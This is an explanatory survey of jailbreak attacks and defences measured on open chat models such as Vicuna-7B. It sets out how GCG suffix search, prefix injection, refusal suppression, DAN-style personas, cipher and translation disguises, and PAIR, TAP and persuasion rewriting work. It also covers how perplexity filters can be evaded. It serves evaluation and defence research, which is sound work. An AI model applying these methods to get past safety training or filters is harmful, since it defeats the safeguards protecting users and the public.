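# Jailbreak attacks and defences compared on a single open chat model

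## What is measured when attacks and defences are tested on one open chat model?

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then to follow a user's instructions. Safety training then teaches it to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a crime. An answer that declines is a refusal, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to avoid one. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to draw an on-topic response to a prompt P, which the model has learned to refuse, by sending an altered prompt P′. If P asks how to make a bomb and the model describes a bath bomb, the attack has not worked because the response is off-topic, and Wei and colleagues label the outcome unclear.

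They trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in the training. First, the model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can bring these into conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of text than the first stage of training, so a model may understand and answer a request in an odd format, such as a cipher, when it would have refused the plain version.

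Researchers have since published many attacks and defences, but it is hard to tell from any one paper how its method compares with the rest. One remedy is to run every attack on a single model that anyone can download, first with no added defence and then with each defence in turn, and count the harmful answers.

### What open weights allow

A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine what the model writes. The models that testers pick usually have seven or eight billion of them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, and tests are repeatable because the model stays the same. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) set their models always to choose the most probable next token (a word or fragment of a word). The only randomness left in local runs came from the arithmetic of the graphics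 processors, and it was usually negligible. A closed model can change between tests. After the same researchers released the prompts that an attack called GCG had produced, its success rate on OpenAI's GPT models dropped to about 5% (100 requests, one prompt each, judged by the open model Llama-3-70B), probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, also depends on open weights. It uses an automated search to find a string of tokens, called an optimised suffix, and adds it to the request. The search calculates how changing each token would alter the chance that the answer opens with agreement. These calculations, called gradients, require access to the weights. Open weights also let defenders retrain the model. In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried three retraining defences on the open model Vicuna-7B, with about 1,000 training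 examples each.

Openness also limits what a successful defence means. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates system-level defences, which surround the model without changing it, from model-level defences, which change the model itself. Input filters that block suspicious prompts and output checks that read answers before release are system-level, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. They can also leave out protective text added to the prompt, although *HarmBench* counts system prompts (standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's message) as model-level. A good result for any of these defences therefore applies to a deployed service, whose operator controls everything between the user and the model, and not to a downloaded copy. Safety fine-tuning does stay with the weights, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight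 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple attacks can also defeat safeguards of this kind.

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send text and read the reply. Zhang and colleagues add a gray-box class for attacks that also need the probabilities the model gave to its output. The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is not firm, because a suffix found with white-box access is only text, and an attacker can search for it on an open model and paste it into a closed one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tests GCG and its relatives this way, using prepared prompts and no access to the target's weights. Other comparisons run white-box and black-box attacks on the same open model, so a higher score may partly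 reflect the attacker's greater access.

### One cell of a comparison

Testing attacks and defences on one model produces a grid of results, with a row for each attack and a column for each defence. Zhang and colleagues built such a grid for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, and its cell for the GCG attack against the self-reminder defence illustrates how each number is produced.

The tester takes a harmful request from a harm benchmark, which is a fixed list of such requests; in this case the list was 50 requests from HarmBench. GCG appends its suffix. Self-reminder then wraps the whole prompt in extra text telling the model to answer responsibly. Vicuna writes an answer. A judge reads the request and the answer and decides whether the jailbreak worked; Zhang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The tester repeats this for the other 49 requests and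 enters the share of successes in the cell. That share is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests that drew an answer judged harmful ÷ requests tested

With no defence, GCG succeeded on 41 of 50 requests (82%). With self-reminder, it succeeded on 6 (12%). That is a drop of 70 percentage points, or a relative drop of 85% (35 of the 41 successes). Both figures are large here, but the two measures diverge when attacks start from different success rates. Two more results from the same grid show this for goal prioritisation, a defence that instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness.

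| Attack and defence | No defence | With defence | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, self-reminder | 82% (41 of 50) | 12% (6 of 50) | 70 | 85% |
| AutoDAN, goal prioritisation | 92% (46 of 50) | 74% (37 of 50) | 18 | 20% |
| In-context attack, goal prioritisation | 24% (12 of 50) | 4% (2 of 50) | 20 | 83% |

In points, goal prioritisation did about equally well against AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by a genetic search, and against the in-context attack, which puts examples of compliance before the request. In relative terms it nearly disposed of the second and hardly touched the first. Luo and Han score defences by the relative drop for each attack, averaged over attacks:

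average relative drop = (1/|A|) Σ (ASRₐ − ASR′ₐ) / ASRₐ

where A is the set of attacks, and ASRₐ and ASR′ₐ are the success rates of attack a before and after the defence. A weak attack counts for as much as a strong one in this average. For the two goal-prioritisation rows it comes to about 51%, although the successes fell only from 58 to 39, which is a third.

The small sample also limits what these results can show. With 50 requests, each one changes a success rate by two percentage points. GCG succeeded on 41 of 50 requests against the undefended model (95% interval about 69% to 90%) and on 6 of 50 with self-reminder (about 6% to 24%), a drop far larger than chance would plausibly explain. TAP, a prompt rewriting attack, scored 76% on the undefended model, six points below GCG, but that gap is only three requests, too few to show which attack is stronger. A few entries in the grid cannot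 be counts out of 50. For example, an attack that puts the request into cipher scored 33.8%, presumably because the figure pools several versions of the attack.

Every cell also depends on the judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a general language model, and on the attempt budget, which is the number of answers the attack may draw from the model for each request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common rule that a request counts as a success if any one of those answers passes the judge. Zhang and colleagues' results table lists no attempt budget, so the percentages above are given here without one.

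In the survey *SoK* (2026), 20 of 28 studies evaluated attacks by success rate alone. A defence that always returned safe-looking but empty answers would do very well on this measure, despite making the model useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses.

### Why one model, and which

Without a common target model, success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers, and showed that the permitted length of the model's answer alone could change the success rate by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges then in use. Testing on the same model removes the largest of these differences if the settings also match, but studies of the same model often use different settings. Chao and colleagues cut answers off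 at 150 tokens and Mazeika and colleagues at 512, and both always selected the most probable token. Nguyen and colleagues instead sampled words from Vicuna and Llama 2 partly at random, using the default setting of a popular program for running models at home.

A fair ranking of attacks on one model can be wrong for the next. Luo and Han ran the same attacks on six models, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench and HarmBench's judge. Suffix attacks got up to 15 tries per request. An attack they call Adaptive, which joins a hand-written template to a suffix found by random search, succeeded on 100% of requests on Vicuna, 2% on Llama 2 and 100% on Llama 3. DSN, a suffix attack closer to GCG, succeeded on 93%, 97% and 30% on the same three models. In a test on Llama 2 alone, Adaptive would have looked worthless, though it was far ahead of DSN on Llama 3. The 2% also reflects the prepared prompts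 more than the method. When the same kind of attack could search for its suffix on the target model, Chao and colleagues got 90% on Llama-2-7B, with Llama-3-70B as judge.

Results for defences may carry over better to other models. Luo and Han chose combinations of defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and found that they still worked on two newer small models. Those combinations consist largely of filters that run outside the model, so they depend less on which model they protect.

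Four models are frequent targets. Vicuna-7B is a 2023 model that the research group LMSYS made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it is relatively weak in safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released the same year, is more cautious. In Chao and colleagues' test, it refused more than 60 of 100 harmless requests, while the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna refused 9. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are models of similar size that Meta and Alibaba, respectively, released in 2024.

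The attack success rates in the grids partly reflect Vicuna's own weakness. When Luo and Han sent it the plain harmful requests, with no attack, 83% succeeded within 15 tries, compared with 7% on Llama 2. An attack that scores 100% on Vicuna under those conditions has therefore raised the success rate by 17 percentage points.

All four are far less capable than the open models of late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the leading open model on 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, 350 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, Llama-3.1-8B scores 7 (Artificial Analysis, *Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B*) and Kimi scores 55 (Willison,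 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The index changes from version to version, so the gap is approximate.

Testers have practical reasons to stay with the old models. Luo and Han tested defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because these models are cheap to run and attacks succeed on them often enough for a defence to show an effect. In pilot runs on the strongest closed models, attack success rates were near zero, which left almost nothing for a defence to reduce. Cost is now a weaker reason to use old models. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with about four times as many parameters as Vicuna-7B, scored 52 on the same index. It is hard to say how the age of the models biases the results. Weak safety training makes attacks look more effective, but a weak model may also fail to follow an elaborate attack, such as one in cipher, that a more capable model would understand.

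### From single attacks to grids

In 2023 a typical paper introduced one attack and compared it with a few earlier ones, using its own choice of requests and judge. Broader comparisons followed early in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences under one procedure, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, tested nine attacks against seven defences on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, leaving out GPT-4 because of the cost. Chao and colleagues added a public leaderboard and an archive of attack prompts that others could rerun. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues tested each of 13 attacks against each of 16 defences on Vicuna alone, and *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) extended the coverage again that December. In September 2026 Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, including combinations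 of defences. A month later Nguyen and colleagues studied the measurement itself, running eight attacks on three models and scoring the results in three ways.

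## How do the attacks work, and which succeed on a model with no added defence?

Most attacks in these grids search for an optimised suffix, have a language model rewrite the request, or put the request into a ready-made template. All of them exploit the two weaknesses in training that Wei and colleagues identified. *Competing objectives* is the conflict between following instructions and refusing, and *mismatched generalisation* is the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covered.

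The prefix injection attack shows how competing objectives work. The prompt tells the model to start its answer with a set phrase, chosen so that an answer is far more likely to follow it than a refusal. The model complies because writing the phrase is harmless, and training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, so the wording of the phrase mattered as well as the instruction to use one.

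### Optimised suffixes

GCG aims at the same kind of opening but uses an automated search to find text that produces it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote a target opening for each request, a short phrase that agrees and restates the request. The search looks for the suffix that makes this opening as likely as possible. Formally, it minimises

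loss = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

where p is the probability that the model, having read the request and the suffix, writes the whole target opening token by token. Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. A complete harmful answer would be too narrow, because many different answers would serve. A single agreeable first word would be too loose, because a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could produce it just as well.

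The search repeats four steps:

1. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, it computes a gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement token would change the loss. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
2. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps, of which it picks 512 at random.
3. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered prompts and measures the true loss, since the gradient is only a rough guide.
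4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

After 500 rounds, the search has run the model about 256,000 times for one request. These runs only measure how likely the opening is and don't generate answers, so they don't count towards the attempt budget, although they account for most of the computation.

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on 100 requests from AdvBench, the harm benchmark they published with it, optimising a separate suffix for each. They counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. GCG succeeded on 99% of requests on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B. An earlier search called AutoPrompt, which fixes one position in advance at each step, reached 95% and 45%. GCG can also optimise one suffix for many requests by adding up their losses. A suffix they optimised on 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones on Vicuna-7B and 84 of 100 on Llama-2-7B.

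In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined why such strings work. Between the user's text and the answer, the chat format inserts a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. They took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to those marker tokens. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed, whereas blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally made a difference. In some layers, the last marker token took in almost all its information from the suffix and almost none from the harmful request.

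The suffix also does more than force an agreeable opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening into the answer themselves and blocked the same connection again, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes.

Suffixes differ greatly in how many requests they work on. The same researchers made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma, each for one request, and tried them on 741 requests, using a trained classifier to judge success. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. The result of any test that uses a handful of prepared suffixes therefore depends on which ones the tester picked.

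Later attacks kept GCG's aim but changed the search method. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't use gradients. It puts the request into a handwritten template, which lists rules about how the answer must begin and which phrases it must avoid, and adds a suffix of 25 tokens. Each step changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable word. The search can run for 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times, and for a hard request it can begin from a suffix that worked on an easier one. The template already keeps the answer on the subject, which may be why a single word is enough of a target here, though Zou and colleagues had thought it too loose.

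This search needs only the model's output probabilities, which are available for some closed models. With up to ten restarts allowed, the attack succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests tested on both Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the top score. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the attack adaptive because they adjusted the template and the search to each model. It appears as SAA in Zhang and colleagues' grid and as Adaptive in Luo and Han's.

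*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps GCG's loss but searches over readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the previous generation. A language model first rewords a handwritten jailbreak prompt many times to create a starting population. In each round, the algorithm scores every prompt by how likely it makes the target opening and carries the best ones over unchanged. It swaps sentences between pairs of the others, and the language model rewords some of the results. A finer search gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. The resulting prompts are fluent, so they can pass a filter that blocks strings of improbable tokens.

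AdvPrompter, another attack in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, trains a language model to write suffixes, so the attacker does not need a new search for each request.

### Prompt rewriting

Rewriting attacks need only the target's replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model attacks another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, notes what might be improved, and writes a new prompt. The attacker keeps the whole history, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

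The attacker model's instructions suggest one of three approaches: logical argument, an appeal to authority, or role-play. Chao, Robey and colleagues found that many short conversations worked well, and settled on 30 conversations of three rounds each, which allows up to 90 attempts. On Vicuna-13B, successful attacks needed ten answers on average.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends this single chain of attempts into a tree, a method called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the variations that look unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers, and the highest-scoring prompts survive into the next round.

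Mehrotra and colleagues also measured how much branching and pruning each contribute, using GPT-4-Turbo as the target, 50 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as judge. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning had less effect on the success rate, which stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many answers.

ReNeLLM, the attack introduced in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), combines rewriting with templates. A language model applies between one and six operations to the request, in random order. It may shorten the text, reorder it, misspell sensitive words, add meaningless characters, translate some words or change the style to slang. An evaluator checks that the rewritten request is still harmful. ReNeLLM then places it in a piece of code, a table or an unfinished text, with blanks for the target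 model to fill in. If the target refuses, the process starts again with a new combination.

In a test on Llama-2-7B with 520 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as judge, ReNeLLM succeeded on 51.2% of requests with one prompt per request, and on 95.8% when success with any of six prompts counted. GCG succeeded on 40.6% in the same test, AutoDAN on 14.8% and PAIR on 4.2%.

Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) reword harmful requests using persuasion techniques from social science. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 techniques under 13 strategies, ranging from evidence and expert endorsement to flattery and threats. Safety-trained models often refuse even to paraphrase a harmful request, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 100 and 230 examples to do it. The fine-tuned model takes a request and the name of a technique and writes a persuasive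 version.

PAP succeeded on more than 92% of requests on Llama-2-7B within ten tries per request, counting only answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the top harm score. Luo and Han got 42% on the same model with 80 tries at each of 100 requests. They used Llama-3-70B to write the prompts and HarmBench's classifier as the judge, and either change could account for much of the gap.

### Templates

A template attack needs no search once someone has written the template. The best-known templates give the model an unrestricted character to play, such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). They exploit competing objectives, because the model can follow the instruction to stay in character only by going against its safety training. Refusal suppression does this more directly by forbidding the phrases that usually begin refusals. When Wei and colleagues reversed those rules so that the prompt encouraged an apology,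 the attack failed on every request in their set.

DeepInception is a prompt template that asks the model to imagine a scene with further scenes nested inside it, and includes the harmful request as part of the fiction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *DeepInception* that a harmful passage may be very unlikely as a direct reply, but much more likely once the model has written several layers of fiction. The in-context attack also relies on the text before the answer, but it uses worked examples of compliance instead of a story.

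Other templates disguise the request, and mismatched generalisation is the better explanation for their success. Wei and colleagues sent requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 from their general training text, but it probably seldom appears in safety training. Ciphers and translation into a language with little training text work in the same way. CodeAttack presents the request as a program to complete, FlipAttack reverses the order of the request's letters or words, and SequentialBreak places the request among a series of other tasks.

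GPTFuzzer generates templates automatically. It starts from human-written templates and has a language model write variants, combine two templates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. It tests each new template on the target model.

### Thirteen attacks on undefended Vicuna

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks on Vicuna-7B-v1.5 in February 2025, using 50 HarmBench requests and Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. By their classification, only GCG needs full access to the model. AutoDAN, SAA and AdvPrompter need output probabilities, and the other nine need only text. Of their 16 defences, three retrain the model. The other 13 operate while the model is in use and filter or change the prompt, alter how the model generates text, or check the answer.

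The table gives each attack's success rate with no defence and its average success rate over the 16 defended versions. The Jailbroken row contains Wei and colleagues' own attacks.

| Attack | Type | No defence | Average with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Genetic search for a readable prompt | 92% | 56.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | Automated template writing | 88% | 31.5% |
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 82% | 18.4% |
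| SAA | Template with optimised suffix | 80% | 17.0% |
| TAP | Rewriting | 76% | 34.1% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting and template | 72% | 18.6% |
| DeepInception | Template | 70% | 39.0% |
| PAIR | Rewriting | 64% | 39.6% |
| Jailbroken | Templates | 46% | 37.6% |
| MultiLingual | Translation | 36% | 23.6% |
| Cipher | Encoding | 33.8% | 14.3% |
| AdvPrompter | Suffix from a trained model | 32% | 18.4% |
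| In-context attack | Examples of compliance | 24% | 11.1% |

With no defence, attacks that search using the model's own probabilities take three of the top four places. AdvPrompter also uses those probabilities but comes second to last, so access to them does not guarantee success. The five attacks from GCG down to DeepInception are within six successful requests of one another, so some of their order is noise. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between AutoDAN (46 of 50, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 97%) and PAIR (32 of 50, about 50% to 76%).

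Encoding and translation attacks did poorly, as mismatched generalisation would predict for a model that reads ciphers and less common languages badly. However, the grid does not distinguish refusals from failures to understand.

The same attacks rank differently in other tests. Chao, Robey and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG on Vicuna-13B, using 100 JailbreakBench requests and an earlier version of Llama Guard as judge. PAIR succeeded on 88% and GCG on 56%, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' grid GCG leads by 82% to 64%. The two tests used different models, requests and judges. In the earlier test, PAIR could also get up to 90 answers per request and stop as soon as the judge accepted one. GCG's results on the two sizes of Vicuna range from 56% in the earlier test to 99% in Zou and colleagues' paper, so a published success rate depends on the set-up as much as on the attack.

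### How defences change the order

AutoDAN stays in first place when the results include defences, but the order below it changes. PAIR rises from eighth to second, and Jailbroken from ninth to fourth. GCG falls from third to a tie for ninth, and SAA from fourth to eleventh. On average, GCG keeps a little over a fifth of its undefended success rate, PAIR about three-fifths and Jailbroken about four-fifths. On these numbers, an attacker would choose GCG over PAIR for an undefended model, but would choose PAIR if they expected one of these 16 defences and did not know which.

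One likely reason is that the search tunes a suffix to an exact string of tokens. A defence that rewords the prompt or adds text around it changes that string, which may stop the suffix from working. A persuasive argument or a story survives rewording better because it works through its meaning. Unreadable text is also easy to detect, and Zhang and colleagues note that two of their defences, the perplexity filter and erase-and-check, work only against attacks that contain it. Including those two in the average makes suffix attacks look weaker than they would with other defences in their place.

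Attack success rates vary widely between defences. AutoDAN averages 56.4% but ranges from 0% to 90%, and one input filter, Prompt Guard, reduced all 13 attacks to zero. DeepInception's 39.0% average is probably too high, because many of the answers the judge counted as successful were stories or repetitions of the question, with no harmful detail.

Some success rates in the grid match exactly, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. GCG and ReNeLLM have the same rate under 9 of the 16 defences, and SAA matches both of them under six of those nine. Under three of the six, all the rates are zero, so the match means little. Under the other three, the attacks share a rate of 10% for one defence, 8% for another and 14% for the third. This agreement is surprising because GCG uses a string of nonsense tokens, while ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request and put it into a coding task.

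The perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, cut the success rates of both GCG and ReNeLLM to 2%, while PAIR's stayed at 64%. ReNeLLM's misspellings and stray characters could explain part of its drop, but not the identical results under defences that work in different ways. The table may contain a compilation error, so ReNeLLM's average of 18.6% deserves less trust than the others.

### Nineteen attacks with equal attempt budgets

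Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not show how much of an attack's score comes from extra tries. Luo and Han addressed this in September 2026 by sorting 19 attacks into five groups and giving every attack in a group the same attempt budget, from 5 to 80 answers per request. An attack with several variants divides the budget among them. The translation attack uses nine languages, so a budget of 36 gives it four tries in each. As is common, an attack counts as successful on a request if any one of its tries succeeds.

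Luo and Han ran the attacks on six undefended models, using 100 JailbreakBench requests and HarmBench's classifier as judge. They sampled the models' answers partly at random, so repeated tries could give different results. Based on the results, they picked five attacks to represent the rest: Adaptive, DSN, refusal suppression, SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM. Their 15 defences all filter the prompt, modify it or check the answer, and none retrains the model. They first measured how much each defence worsened ordinary answers and kept the four least damaging of each kind. This left 11 defences, because one both filters prompts and checks answers. They then tested these 11, alone and in combination, against the five attacks.

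The table shows their results for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and, for comparison, Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the plain request's results on each model with the same number of tries.

| Group and attempt budget | Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain request (Vicuna / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared suffixes, 15 | Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 83% / 22% |
| | GCG | 100% | 40% | |
| | AmpleGCG | 98% | 26% | |
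| | DSN | 93% | 30% | |
| | I-GCG | 91% | 8% | |
| Style templates, 5 | Prefix injection | 99% | 10% | 58% / 16% |
| | Refusal suppression | 94% | 46% | |
| | Encyclopedia style | 80% | 7% | |
| Personas, 5 | AIM | 100% | 33% | 58% / 16% |
| | Developer mode | 99% | 59% | |
| | DAN | 95% | 57% | |
| Disguises, 36 | SequentialBreak | 100% | 100% | 94% / 26% |
| | Translation | 100% | 88% | |
| | CodeAttack | 99% | 100% | |
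| | FlipAttack | 98% | 81% | |
| Written by a language model, 80 | ReNeLLM | 91% | 91% | 98% / 27% |
| | TAP | 75% | 33% | |
| | GPTFuzzer | 73% | 79% | |
| | PAP | 70% | 94% | |

AmpleGCG trains a model to generate suffixes, I-GCG is a refinement of GCG's search, and DSN searches for suffixes that suppress refusals.

On Vicuna, 11 of the 19 attacks had success rates of 95% or more, which leaves very little room to rank them. The personas did as well as the best optimised suffixes with a third of the tries and no computation. All four attacks in the last group did worse than the plain request, which reached 98% with the same 80 tries. This may be because rewriting sometimes changes a request so much that the answer no longer fits the original, but Luo and Han did not test this.

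The suffix results also make the attacks look stronger than they are on this model, because one of the five prepared GCG suffixes and two of the five DSN suffixes came from searches that Luo and Han ran on Vicuna-7B itself.

Success rates differ much more between attacks on Llama-3.1-8B than on Vicuna. SequentialBreak, CodeAttack and Adaptive succeeded on every request, whereas prefix injection, encyclopedia style and I-GCG did worse than the plain request. PAP ranks last on Vicuna but near the top on Llama, which fits the idea that attacks that rely on the target following a long argument or an unusual format could well work better on a more capable model. Adaptive probably does better than the other prepared suffixes because of its handwritten template, since a suffix alone transfers less reliably from the model it was found on.

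Both studies include three of the same attacks in their language-model or template-writing categories, but only TAP scored about the same on Vicuna in each. TAP scored 76% for Zhang and colleagues and 75% for Luo and Han, while GPTFuzzer scored 88% and 73%, and ReNeLLM 72% and 91%. Luo and Han used small open models to write the prompts, whereas the original attacks used ChatGPT or GPT-3.5, so attacks with the same name can rely on attacker models of different strength.

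### Newer closed models

Most of these attacks are far weaker against recent closed models, and the attack families rank differently than on Vicuna. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on up to 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. PAIR could draw up to 96 answers per request, TAP searched three levels deep, and PAP had a single try. The static templates were six fixed transformations, including Base64, ciphers, DAN and encyclopedia framing, each tried once.

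| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The PAIR runs covered only part of the request list. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised its numbers.

Rewriting with feedback worked best on these models, whereas on Vicuna simple personas had beaten TAP. The static templates' figures are shares of attempts, with six attempts per request, so they understate the share of requests for which at least one template worked. But even if the templates' 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, they would cover only about 1% of the list, far below TAP.

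However, these were mostly well-known templates from 2023, and newer disguises have done better. On Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, Luo and Han found that SequentialBreak succeeded on 60% of 100 requests and CodeAttack on 24%, each within 36 tries, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. TAP succeeded on 17% within 80 tries, and the three personas succeeded on 1% or less within five.

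Luo and Han tested optimised suffixes, which Franco did not, on Claude Sonnet 4 with 15 tries per request. GCG's prepared suffixes succeeded on 2% of requests, compared with 5% for requests sent without an attack. Adaptive, which uses a handwritten template, succeeded on 44%.

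## How much do input filters stop?

An input filter checks each prompt before the chat model sees it and blocks the ones it flags. Some filters look for improbable text, some for wording typical of jailbreaks, and some for harmful requests. Others repeat a check on altered copies of the prompt. An attack that works very well on an undefended model can be among the easiest for a filter to catch.

### Perplexity filters

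A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model gives a very low probability. For a prompt of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

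If the scoring model gives the four tokens of a readable phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is (1/0.01)^(1/4), or about 3.2. Four tokens from an optimised suffix might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gives a perplexity of about 3,200. A filter with a threshold between these two values would block the suffix and pass the phrase.

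GCG's suffixes have high perplexity because its search picks tokens only for their effect on the target's answer, not for readability. PAIR uses a language model to write its prompts, and text written by one language model is usually probable under another.

Perplexity averages over the whole prompt, so a long template can hide a short suffix. If the four odd tokens follow 36 readable ones that are as predictable as the first phrase, the perplexity of all 40 is only about 6. One remedy is to score parts of the prompt separately. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a page on its guardrail software, lists a check on the perplexity of the prefix and suffix. Luo and Han considered a filter that scores ten tokens at a time, but did not test it against attacks because it was not among the four input filters that harmed ordinary answers least.

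A simple perplexity threshold can also block harmless prompts. According to *Proj CJI Paper Reading*, a reader's notes on a 2023 paper by Alon and Kamfonas, filtering on perplexity alone gave many false alarms on a varied mix of prompts. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier that uses both perplexity and prompt length.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-7B, the perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 82% to 2%. It had little effect on two attacks that use fluent prompts, as PAIR stayed at 64% and AutoDAN fell only from 92% to 90%. Luo and Han found much the same on Vicuna, using 100 requests and HarmBench's classifier as judge. The suffix attack DSN, allowed 15 tries per request, fell from 93% to 1%, while refusal suppression stayed at 94% with five tries and SequentialBreak at 100% with 36.

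The two studies disagree about two other attacks. Zhang and colleagues' filter cut SAA's success rate from 80% to 0%, but Luo and Han's left the same kind of attack, which they call Adaptive, at 100%. The averaging effect could explain this, since the attack puts a short suffix after a long handwritten template. Whether a filter catches the attack would then depend on the threshold, the scoring model and the suffix.

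ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 72% to 2% under a perplexity filter in Zhang and colleagues' grid, even though its prompts are mostly readable. In Luo and Han's test it went from 91% to 94%, a difference small enough to come from random sampling of the answers. The grid's figures for ReNeLLM were already suspect because so many match GCG's exactly, and Luo and Han's result makes an error more likely. The 2% is therefore weak evidence that perplexity filters stop ReNeLLM.

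### Filters that test altered copies

Erase-and-check removes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety check on each shortened copy. In its simplest form, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If an attacker adds a suffix of d tokens or fewer, one of these copies is exactly the original request. The filter therefore blocks the prompt if its safety check recognises the original request as harmful, whatever the suffix contains.

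This guarantee holds only for added text. If the attacker rewords or translates the request, erasing text cannot restore the original. The method also needs up to d + 1 checks per prompt, and each check adds a chance of blocking a harmless request by mistake.

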